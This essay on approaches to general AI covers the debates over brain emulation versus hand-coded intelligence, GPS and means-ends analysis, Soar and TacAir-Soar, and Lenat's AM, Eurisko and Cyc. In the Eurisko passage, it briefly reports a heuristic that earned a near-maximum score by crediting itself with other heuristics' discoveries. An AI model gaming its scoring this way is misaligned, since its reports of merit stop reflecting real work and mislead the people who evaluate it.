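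Natural selection favoured brains that processed signals well, so Hanson expects brains to have this insulation too. The weather doesn't have it, because it wasn't selected to do a job. To emulate a brain, then, people would have to identify the signals and how each part turns its inputs into outputs, but could leave out the rest. Hanson points out that a brain keeps working after a knock on the head, and that people on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters can still do most jobs. He thinks an em resembling a person on a mild drug would be good enough for most work, so it wouldn't have to be an exact copy.

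He also cited the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. These devices don't reproduce all the physics of an ear, but their users can do most of what people with natural ears can do.

Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, called the artificial ear example "particularly inapt". Engineers had known how to convert sound into electrical signals, as an ear does, for more than a century. They understood the ear's job and built a device that does it in a quite different way, without scanning a natural ear and porting it. Nobody understands most of the brain's functions this well.

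Lee is right about the ears, but his point favours rewriting functions over emulating cells, because people made the artificial ear by rewriting a function. Users need time, often months, to learn to interpret an implant's signals, so a healthy brain makes up for some of the device's faults. An em built entirely from approximate parts would have no healthy brain to help it.

Lee also complained that Hanson had changed his claim, having said in the interview that nobody had to understand the brain in detail but now saying that people had to identify its signals and learn how its parts transform them. Hanson replied that they would need only a decent signal model of each type of cell, and that good models of some types already existed. He later told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that nobody needs to know why the cells work together at higher levels. This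 seems a fair answer, because a theory of how a cell responds to signals is much less than a theory of thinking.

Lee's other example was protein folding. Biologists knew the sequences of many proteins and much of the chemistry, but still found it extremely hard to work out the folded shapes. He wrote that the general problem was believed to be "NP-hard", meaning no known method can solve every case without the amount of computation growing unmanageably as the cases get larger. In his view, even the most powerful computers would probably be unable to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. Knowing all of a system's parts and rules therefore doesn't guarantee that a computer can predict its behavior, and Lee thought the same might be true of 100 billion neurons.

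A reader objected that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and gives little information about typical ones, and Lee accepted this as an important caveat. Nine years later, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory measurements, so Lee was too pessimistic about proteins. But AlphaFold 2 learned from proteins whose shapes were already known, and it predicts a protein's shape from its sequence without simulating the physical process of folding. Its success is therefore better evidence for learned AI than for emulation.

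Whether growing errors matter depends on what the emulation is for. Joshua Grass, another of Lee's readers, distinguished predicting a brain from simulating one. Suppose someone kept a brain alive in a jar, ran a scan of it on a computer with the same inputs, and compared the two a year later. If they matched, the computer would have predicted the brain. If they differed but both still worked properly, it would have simulated a brain without predicting that particular brain. Similarly, a weather model can get the rain wrong three weeks ahead and still produce believable weather.

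Lee's objection therefore works against anyone who promises to forecast a particular person's behaviour, but it doesn't show that an em would be incompetent. A consistent error in one direction could make an em incompetent, though. If every simulated cell were slightly too excitable, the emulation might go into something like a seizure, and its makers would learn this only by running it.

Readers of Overcoming Bias also questioned whether brains are insulated in the way Hanson's argument requires. One argued that an ear maintains a fixed relation between input and output, whereas a thinking brain searches for whatever action works best in its surroundings. This is not a strong objection, because each cell could still have a simple job within that larger search. Another reader compared the organs of an evolved body to the pages of a book, whose divisions are real but don't help anyone copy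 the contents. This is harder to answer, because evolution doesn't favor tidy designs for their own sake, and a cell may use some detail that an engineer would discard as noise.

### Complicated circuits with simple jobs

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, accepts that brains may do some things in ways nobody will ever disentangle. He agrees with Hanson that only a small part of the brain's activity matters, but concludes that people should rewrite the brain's functions rather than copy its cells.

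He gives the example of a cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters, the stomatogastric ganglion, which drives the muscles of the stomach. It has only about thirty neurons, and neuroscientists have studied it for decades without fully explaining how they work together. But what the circuit produces is a rhythm, and a programmer who needs a rhythm can get one from a single line:

*y* = sin(2π*ft*)

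Here *t* is the time and *f* is the number of beats per second.

Byrnes generalises from this case. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so a useful circuit must help them exploit some regularity. People should therefore be able to understand what the circuit does and why that helps, even if its mechanism is too tangled to follow. They can then write ordinary code to do the same job.

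He is most confident about the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He sees it as a fairly uniform learning machine that builds a model of the world and uses it to choose actions that bring rewards. Any odd mechanism that improves it must, for example, make its predictions more accurate or its searches smarter, and programmers can write code for improvements like these.

Byrnes therefore concludes, odd as it sounds, that the main principles of human intelligence may be much easier to understand than those of a worm with 100 neurons. Explaining the whole worm requires accounting for every quirk, including accidents and quirks that help only once in several generations. Someone who wants human intelligence has a definite target, such as holding a conversation or inventing a technology, and can ignore whatever doesn't contribute to it.

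Byrnes makes an exception for innate instincts, which he places mainly in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, two older structures deep in the brain. Evolution would keep a reaction that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, but the reaction would have no tidy reason behind it and no simple specification. Byrnes doesn't think AGI needs human instincts, though he thinks understanding our social instincts would help people build AGI with good motives.

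The argument is weakest where it infers that something is simple because it is useful. A telephone directory is useful, but no short rule generates its contents. Byrnes can reply that the cortex learns such contents, so programmers only need to write the learning algorithm. This reply works if people acquire most of their abilities by one general method. But if Zador is right that animals inherit many specific abilities, the exception could cover much more than reflexes, including the built-in expectations that guide how a child learns.

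The stomach circuit also does a little more than the sine wave. It keeps its rhythm going as the animal warms and cools, and chemical signals from elsewhere in the body change the rhythm. A full replacement would take more than one line of code, but it would still be far shorter than a simulation of thirty neurons and their chemistry.

### How many insights does intelligence take?

Byrnes is optimistic about the algorithms of one part of the brain. In 2008, Yudkowsky made the broader claim that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. He used "architecture" to mean a system's basic way of learning and reasoning, as opposed to the facts it holds. His standard example was the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with rules for updating beliefs about them.

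He thought that people who hoped to build AI by copying the brain were avoiding the real problem. If all you know about flight is that birds do it, he argued, you will have trouble building a flying machine. You need to understand lift, which shows how something can fly without being much like a bird. Stars, chemistry and life all seemed mysterious until scientists understood them, and then they became much easier to work with. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, restates this position but says researchers are still far from the understanding it calls for.

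Yudkowsky's other reason was the brain's faults. He saw the human brain as a hasty modification of an ape's brain, produced by evolution, which has no foresight. People fumble simple problems, and he didn't think most of these failures were unavoidable, so he concluded that a cleaner design should exist. Hanson replied that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without any idea how to make a car.

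Hanson's main objection was that such insights are rare and that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers told him that proposed new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and he thought most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough for existing methods. He argued that AI systems mainly lacked content, meaning knowledge that helps a system decide what to pay attention to. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million (2²⁰), which he thought was far too little for a single AI to suddenly overtake the rest of the world, as Yudkowsky feared.

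Yudkowsky answered that people should first ask whether compact insights exist and then, separately, whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. The genome argument is relevant to the first question but hardly to the second.

In another exchange, Hanson said that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy". Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby was not an example of that. Hanson replied that a baby inherits a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults direct its attention and tell it things. He said an AI would have to find a way to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows.

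Language models have since provided a test of both positions. Their developers train a fairly simple, general architecture on a large share of what people have written. Whether or not the result counts as human-level, it is much too capable for "pure fantasy" to be a good description. But Hanson was right that a system would need to inherit human knowledge, and written text turned out to be a practical way to pass it on. He was also right that cheaper hardware was important.

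Yudkowsky was right that a general learner could go a long way with little built-in knowledge, but wrong to think deep insight had to come first. His 2008 list of five misguided proposals began with raising enough money for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and running the best available neural networks on it. This is the closest of the five to what AI companies went on to do. He said that brain scanning and simulated evolution would work eventually (though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon), but he didn't say the same of the supercomputer proposal.

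In *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a reader replied that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that work but that people don't understand. The success of neural networks doesn't answer Yudkowsky's other warning, that builders who don't understand their AI can't expect to predict whether it will behave well.

### The argument that AGI is impossible

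Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that none of this can lead to AGI. They argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that copying the brain is the only possible route and that it is closed. Smith's colleague William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, takes their argument apart. In outline it runs:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
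2. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can build a model that predicts a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" in a technical sense. The behaviour of such a system depends on more than the last step or two of its history, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. They say that data from such a system never fit a predictive model, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

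Rapaport accepts, for the sake of argument, that the brain is complex, but disputes the first and fourth steps. He says AI researchers are trying to reproduce cognitive abilities such as perception, reasoning and understanding language, and may not need to model the organ that produces them in people. A perfect emulation would also have to copy a particular person, whereas an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability.

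Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith's fourth step wrongly infers "no possible method" from "no known method". Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite that result as a model of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof of their own. They say modelling complex systems would take discoveries greater than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

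Landgrebe and Smith also claim that approximate models must fail because their results diverge from reality exponentially. This is a stronger form of Lee's weather argument, and the answer is again that a model can diverge from one particular brain and still behave intelligently. Rapaport adds that people, too, act on incomplete models of the world. He thinks a self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if it could never be perfectly safe.

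Their argument fails because "emulate" must mean the same thing throughout, and neither possible meaning supports every step. If it means copying a brain precisely enough to predict it, the first step is false, because a machine could be intelligent without being a precise copy of anyone. If it means a rough working imitation, the first step is still doubtful and the fourth loses its support, because engineers routinely use approximate models of complex systems such as turbulent air.

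More concretely, Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to reply suitably in any conversation as a whole. When Rapaport replied in July 2023, ChatGPT was in public use, and he noted that it arguably does what they had ruled out, though he distinguished this from understanding language.

### What each side expected to come first

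Moravec expected a combination of techniques to succeed. He thought programs for perception, then the less favored approach, would contribute the most, and that reasoning programs would continue to lack common sense. Lee wrote in the comments under his post that if strong AI ever arrived, it would be because people had understood the brain at a high level and then written the software from scratch. Byrnes guessed that researchers would turn a vague understanding of the neocortex into AGI within a few decades.

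In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought some form of machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in their book, Hanson thought brain emulation was more likely to succeed first, while Yudkowsky thought direct coding was. In January 2016, Hanson still expected emulations to be about a century away, according to Splice Today's *Hanson* (2016), an account of a talk he gave in New York.

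By October 2026, nobody had emulated a human brain or written a program by hand that came near general human competence. The most general systems were language models, which could converse on almost any subject and write working software, though researchers disagreed about whether any of them was AGI.

Hanson's definition of ordinary AI includes language models, so the approach he bet against is well ahead. The hundred years his prediction covers have hardly begun, and the success of language models doesn't show that brain cells are hard to model. But he had assumed that people would need to understand all of the brain's functions to replace them, and the developers of language models didn't need to.

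Neither Yudkowsky's direct coding nor the high-level understanding that Lee expected has arrived. Moravec was right that common sense would come from systems that process large amounts of raw data rather than from reasoning programs, though the data were mostly text, not sights and sounds. The most accurate of these predictions came from a reader who told Hanson that learned systems would beat ems, though that reader expected them to learn mainly in simulated worlds.

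## The General Problem Solver and Soar

Researchers first tried to write a general mind by hand half a century before Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether anyone could. Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology had written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in symbolic logic. Its methods suited only logic, so in 1957 they began the General Problem Solver (GPS), the first program meant to work in any subject. They described it at a conference in Paris, and the magazine Computers and Automation printed their paper in 1959.

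To model GPS on people, Newell and Simon asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, then wrote a program to go through the same steps. Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *GPS* describes the ambition as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. The program's success therefore depended heavily on whoever wrote the description.

### Means-ends analysis

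GPS represents a problem in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in mathematics the objects are formulas and the operators are rules of inference. Solving a problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the object you have to the one you want.

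Trying every sequence would take far too long, so GPS relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated the main one, means-ends analysis, with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start because it needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, the shop doesn't know that he needs one, and a telephone can tell it. In GPS, the same reasoning runs as a loop:

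1. Compare the current object with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look in a table for an operator that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the operator applies, use it and return to step 1.
4. If it doesn't apply, set a subgoal of reaching an object to which it does, and work on that subgoal in the same way.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how the subgoals nest. Three discs of different sizes sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose the program treats each misplaced disc as a difference, and the largest as the most important difference.

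The large disc has to go to C, but the other two are on top of it, so the program sets a subgoal of moving them to B. The medium disc can't move because the small one is on top of it, so the program sets another subgoal of moving the small disc to C, which is a legal move. The program makes that move, then the ones it had put off: medium to B, small onto medium, large to C. It compares again and finds the medium disc on the wrong peg, with the small one on top. It moves small to A, medium to C and small to C, finishing in seven moves, the fewest possible.

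People solving the puzzle often begin with trial and error and only later work out that they should clear the way for the largest disc. GPS followed this plan from the start because someone had ranked the discs by size, largest first. If the small disc had been ranked first, GPS would have moved it to C immediately. Its next subgoal would have been to move the medium disc to C, but the small disc would have been in the way. Moving the small disc off C would have brought back a difference ranked as more important, and GPS rejects subgoals that are no easier than the goal they serve, so it would probably have got stuck.

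The paper in Computers and Automation traces a logic problem in the same way. GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The finished derivation has three steps: swap the two halves, rewrite "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", and swap P and Q. GPS went through sixteen goals and subgoals to find them, abandoning one because the first rule it tried created a difference as hard as the one it was supposed to remove.

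GPS had a second heuristic, planning, which worked on a simplified copy of the problem. In logic, the copy left out the connectives (words such as "and" and "or") and the order of the terms. Several of the twelve rules then changed nothing and dropped out, and a solution to the simplified problem could guide the search in the full one.

### What people had to supply

Newell, Shaw and Simon called their program general because its problem-solving methods stayed the same, while people wrote new definitions for each subject. For logic, they supplied the twelve rules, six kinds of difference, a ranking of those differences and a table showing which rules affected which differences. They thought it would be easy to write a program that worked out the table from the rules, but in this version they filled it in themselves.

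George Ernst and Newell tested how far this separation could go in *GPS* (1969), a book based on a 1966 thesis. They gave a revised GPS eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, the river-crossing puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, measuring water with jugs, integrating simple mathematical expressions, parsing sentences and completing series of letters. It solved all but the puzzle of crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which has no solution. Ernst and Newell were mainly interested in how many kinds of task one program could handle, and kept the examples small.

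The preparation looked much alike from task to task:

| Task | Objects | Operators | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic logic | Formulas | Twelve rules for rewriting formulas | Six, such as a missing variable or terms in the wrong order |
| Tower of Hanoi | Arrangements of discs on pegs | Move a disc, if the rules allow it | Each disc's peg, largest disc first |
| Monkey and bananas | Where the monkey and the box are, and what the monkey is holding | Walk, push the box, climb, take the bananas | The monkey's place, the box's place, the contents of its hand |

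The last task comes from experiments in which a hungry ape has to work out that it can stand on a box to reach fruit hanging from the ceiling. The ape has to notice the box among everything else in the cage and realise that something it has only sat on or thrown about could also be a step. GPS received a description that listed only three things, including the box, and four possible actions, including climbing it, so it only had to search a few dozen combinations. The people who wrote the description had already done the difficult part by deciding what mattered.

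Newell and his colleagues were open about all of this, but the program's name obscured it. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that the name had caused needless excitement and jokingly suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. His alternative is a fair description of what the program did, though it perhaps undervalues the discovery that one short method could work on logic, puzzles and integration.

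The length of GPS's code is a poor guide to how short a general program could be, because GPS also needed a handwritten description of each new subject. Nobody wrote one for an open-ended subject such as holding a conversation or running a shop, where it is hard even to list the objects.

### Simon's forecasts and Lighthill's explosion

In a talk in November 1957, Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think", and that the range of problems they could handle would soon match that of the human mind. He and Newell published the talk in 1958 with four forecasts for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics valued; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

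None of these came true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after forty years instead of ten. It used special chess hardware and a method of evaluating positions that people had tuned with the help of grandmasters. In his 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not do so in 1985, and still could not in 2026.

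In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI that it had commissioned from James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids. He attributed the field's disappointments largely to what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine the facts a program stores grows far faster than the number of facts. If an answer requires combining three facts, a store of 100 facts offers 161,700 combinations, while a store of 10,000 offers about 167 billion, roughly a million times as many.

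Long chains of reasoning have the same problem. With GPS's twelve logic rules, there are at least 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, sequences of ten steps. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need 17 hours for ten steps and 120 million years for twenty. If a heuristic left only two rules to try at each step, the twenty-step search would take about a second, but a sixty-step search would still take some 36,500 years.

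The computer scientist John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The GPS paper supports him, since heuristics exist to cut down searches. But the problem remained unsolved. Lighthill thought programs did well only where people had built in detailed knowledge of a particular subject, and such programs weren't general. British support for AI shrank after his report. Wang writes that mainstream AI as a whole gradually gave up general-purpose systems for special-purpose ones in the 1970s and 1980s. The group behind a project called Cyc instead bet that general systems lacked knowledge, which people could write down by hand.

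### Soar: what to do when stuck

Newell kept to the original goal. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), he increasingly worked on the limits and inflexibilities that had kept GPS and related programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. His collaborators John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom wrote in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) that he spent his whole career on one question, the nature of the mind. The three built Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's tasks. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) dates the first version to 1982, and Laird described the system in his doctoral thesis the following year.

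Soar stores its knowledge of how to do things as production rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The rules stay in long-term memory, while a smaller working memory describes the current situation and goal. A rule fires when its conditions match what is in working memory, and many can fire at once. *Score* (2023) explains that rules can add detail to the description of the situation and suggest operators, but only an operator can change it. Soar collects the suggestions, picks one operator, applies it and starts again.

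GPS chose operators by a fixed procedure. In Soar, any rule can contribute to the choice, so a programmer can add advice about one situation without changing the rest. Soar reaches what its designers call an impasse when its rules propose no operator, propose two that rank equally, or propose one that they don't specify how to carry out. It then creates a subgoal of resolving the impasse and works on it with the same rules and the same cycle. GPS created a subgoal when an operator didn't fit the current situation, but Soar creates one for any gap in its knowledge, including a lack of rules for choosing the next step.

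When Soar resolves an impasse, it stores the result through a process called chunking. It traces which facts about the original situation the result depended on, then writes a new rule with those facts as the conditions and the result as the action. In the Tower of Hanoi, a Soar program with only the rules of the game would hit an impasse on the first move, because the small disc can go to B or C. It could set a subgoal, simulate both moves, and find that C leads to a solution in seven moves. The new rule would create a preference for moving the small disc to the target peg whenever three discs are stacked on another peg, so the impasse would not recur.

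Newell's group measured the effect of chunking on a harder task by rebuilding part of R1, a commercial program that worked out how to assemble the parts in a customer's computer order. A version with little built-in guidance took 1,731 decisions on one small order. With chunking on, it took 485, because rules it learned early in the order helped later. On a second run through the same order, it took 7 decisions.

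The impressive drop from 1,731 to 7 came on an identical order, and everything in the new rules followed from what Soar already had. Chunking turns slow reasoning into fast reaction, much as practice does for people, but it can't add the fact that boxes are good for standing on unless Soar's rules already imply it. Chunking could also slow the system down, because some learned rules took more time to match against working memory than they saved. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom analysed these "expensive chunks" in 1990 and proposed limiting what a rule's conditions could express.

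Soar's designers later gave it a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory for past events, but these start out nearly empty. A main criticism in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) is that Soar agents come with no general knowledge. Someone has to supply the knowledge an agent needs for each job, as Ernst and Newell did for GPS.

### Five thousand rules for a pilot

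TacAir-Soar was the largest test of how much that would take. Randolph Jones, Laird and colleagues described it in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999). The US military trains commanders in simulated battles and wanted simulated pilots that behaved like real ones without a person controlling each aircraft. TacAir-Soar could fly most of the missions that American fixed-wing aircraft fly. It followed a plan, kept track of other aircraft, talked with controllers and wingmen, and accepted new orders in flight.

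TacAir-Soar had about 5,200 production rules. Its developers wrote them from what military experts told them about tactics and procedure, and did not rely on chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, to acquire them. In October 1997 the program flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War, a continuous 48-hour training exercise with more than 700 scheduled flights.

This was serious engineering, with a better record than most projects that set out to build general intelligence. A general architecture ran thousands of rules together in real time for two days, which answers part of Lighthill's worry. Adding knowledge didn't bring the program to a stop, because the rules determined what it did and it rarely had to search.

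TacAir-Soar avoided the combinatorial explosion in the way Lighthill had described, though, by using detailed human knowledge of one subject. The simulator also supplied positions and radar contacts as data, so the simulated pilots never had to interpret images. None of the 5,200 rules would have helped with everyday tasks. Soar could use knowledge but had no easy way to acquire it. A second profession would have needed thousands of rules of its own, and the everyday knowledge that all professions share would have needed an unknown number more.

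### Soar and language models

Soar remains in use, and Laird and his colleagues still develop it. The February 2026 edition of Wang's overview gives it as an example of reproducing the mind's functions. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) contrasts Soar, which aims at general AI agents with complex abilities, with ACT-R, another long-lived architecture, used mainly to model human behaviour in psychology experiments.

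Some designers have built systems like Soar that use a language model in place of its rules. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses Soar as the standard example for organising language agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions as well as producing text. Like Soar, such an agent can have a working memory for the task at hand, long-term memories for facts, past events and skills, and a loop that proposes actions, selects one and carries it out. The paper singles out Soar's ability to add to its own rules, which amounts to a program updating its source code. A language agent can do something similar by adding working code to its long-term memory of skills.

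In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025), Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird argue that builders of LLM agents keep arriving at designs that older architectures already had, and that the patterns still missing suggest what to work on next. The resemblance is real, but it may show only that any agent needs somewhere to keep its goals and some way to choose what to do.

Laird's group has also tried the opposite arrangement, in which Soar stays in charge and asks a language model for the knowledge it lacks. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2024), Kirk, Wray and colleagues had a Soar agent control a simulated robot doing household jobs such as tidying a kitchen. The agent asked the model where each object should go and got several answers. It then checked whether it could understand each answer, whether the things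 mentioned were in the room and whether the robot could do what the answer required. It sent faulty answers back for repair and chose among the rest. The agent completed between 77 and 94 per cent of the task without help. When a person oversaw its choices, it completed the whole task, and the person mostly had to say only yes or no.

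## Cyc: writing down common sense by hand

Soar's designers left each agent's builder to supply the knowledge for its job. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, set out to supply the everyday knowledge that all jobs share. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), paid people to write common sense down as statements in logic, so that a computer could reason with them. Lenat ran it until he died in 2023.

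Turing imagined sixty people spending fifty years typing in an adult's mind. Cyc came closer to that than any other project, with about fifty people working on it for four decades.

### Two programs that ran dry

Lenat had first tried a less laborious approach. For his doctoral thesis in 1976 he wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics and searched for interesting new concepts. It kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by how promising it looked, and always did the highest-scoring one.

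One heuristic was to loosen any test that almost never came out true. Two sets are almost never equal, so a looser test might check only whether they have the same number of members. Grouping sets by that test amounts to counting their members. From there AM reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

Lenat watched the runs and named the concepts, so he was the one who noticed that one of them was the primes. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that his thesis described the heuristics too vaguely for anyone to rebuild the program. Lenat never published the code, so outsiders could not judge how much of the mathematics he had built in.

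After its early successes, AM slid back into elementary arithmetic and stopped. Lenat estimated that each discovery had drawn on about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic had helped with about two dozen discoveries. That is about one discovery per heuristic, so getting more discoveries meant writing more heuristics.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was supposed to find its own heuristics. AM had stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, where a small change to a mathematical function often gives another sensible function. Small changes to a heuristic nearly always gave nonsense, so Lenat designed a language that suited heuristics better. In 1981 he used Eurisko to enter a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design a fleet of warships on a fixed budget. Eurisko fought simulated battles overnight, and each morning Lenat deleted its worst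 heuristics and added some of his own. Most players brought about 20 large ships, but Lenat won with 96, mostly slow ones with thick armour and many small missiles. He won again the next year under new rules. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40 per cent.

Eurisko also produced a heuristic that earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of whatever the other heuristics found. Eventually Eurisko too stopped making new discoveries, because it had only a limited number of heuristics for making heuristics.

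Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they know so much about the world and can draw analogies from all of it. A doctor, for example, might treat an infection as an invasion and try to contain it. Both failures fit this explanation, but they would also fit a search method that stalls no matter how much knowledge it has. Running a program like Eurisko on top of a large stock of common sense would have tested which explanation was right. Lenat planned to do this in the last stage of Cyc, which the project never reached.

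### Writing what encyclopedias leave out

There were practical reasons for Cyc as well. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules in a single field, were brittle, meaning that they failed on anything their builders had not foreseen. Lenat liked to describe a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had reported reddish spots. Expert systems were also laborious to extend.

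Lenat and his colleagues thought one large stock of general knowledge would help with both problems. A program could fall back on general rules when its special ones failed. Someone adding a new fact could find a similar one, copy it and edit the details, which would get easier as the stock grew.

The Cyc team started with encyclopedia articles, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Within a few years Lenat had decided that the computer needed the knowledge the articles left out because every reader already had it. He used two test sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To follow them, a reader needs some idea of death, time and war, and of why a general might mourn an enemy.

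In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, explain how Cyc's staff looked for such knowledge. The staff read ordinary text and asked what the writer had taken for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. So the staff had to write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then generalized each statement as far as they could while keeping it usually true: animals have heads, a thing with a head has only one, and two animals never share one.

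The staff wrote these statements, or assertions, in a logical language, CycL. One of Lenat and Marcus's examples is that people love their children. Without the marks that CycL puts in front of names, it looks roughly like this:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person) (parent ?X ?Y))
  (loves ?X ?Y))
```

The question marks indicate variables, so the rule applies to every person who has a child, and its conclusion is that the parent loves that child.

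CycL gives each event a label of its own, and people can attach as many facts to it as they like. For "John gave Mary a book", these could include who gave, who received and when. A relation with three slots, for John, Mary and the book, would have nowhere to put "last August" or "in the library". The philosopher Donald Davidson had analysed sentences about actions in this way, and Cyc employed a good many philosophers. Around 1990 the team estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes to work out, enter and test.

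### Exceptions and contexts

Some parents don't love their children, so Cyc treats a rule like the one above, like almost everything else it contains, as true only by default. If Cyc's rules imply both a statement and its opposite, the program collects the arguments on each side and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most people in Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc chooses the argument about Vitoria because it is more specific.

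Assertions can also clash because they hold in different settings or at different times. Jedi exist in *Star Wars* but not in reality, and a king who reigns in one decade may be dead in the next. Cyc's staff therefore put every assertion into a context, or microtheory, with its own background assumptions. The program can name several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real-world context without contradiction.

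Contexts also save writing. Assertions in a context for 2023 don't each need to begin with "in the year 2023", and a context for Canadian professional hockey inherits everything in the contexts for hockey and for Canadian sports. Lenat and Marcus count about 10,000 named contexts. But someone has to choose the right one for each new assertion, and three researchers who studied the version released to academics reported in 2010 that choosing could easily take a trained person several minutes.

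### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus work through a small inference. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. Six default rules are enough:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children, so the girl is this person's child.
2. People love their children, so this person loves her.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so this person knows that she walked.
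4. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment, and nobody had seen her walk before because she never had.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so this person is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

To prove that the person is smiling, the program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines statements two at a time, and stops when it derives a contradiction. These steps also serve as its explanation. This is an advantage over a language model, whose account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

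A chain of default rules is less reliable than the individual rules in it, though. If each of the six rules held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). Cyc doesn't calculate this, because Lenat's team had removed its numerical measures of certainty by 1989 and preferred to weigh arguments.

The search is easy with six rules, but millions of rules cause the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. CycL made this worse, because Lenat wanted people to be able to write nearly anything in it that they can say in English, and no known method reasons quickly in a logic that expressive. Most designers of logical systems choose a simpler logic. Lenat's team kept CycL for people to write in and also stored the same knowledge in other forms, each with a fast reasoner suited to it.

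Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One of them answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. It stores in advance everything that each place lies inside, so it needs only one lookup, whereas a general method would go from city to state to country and onwards. Like the addition table, it uses memory to save time. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical ones. On each problem, the fastest reasoner that can make progress does so, and then all of them check what remains.

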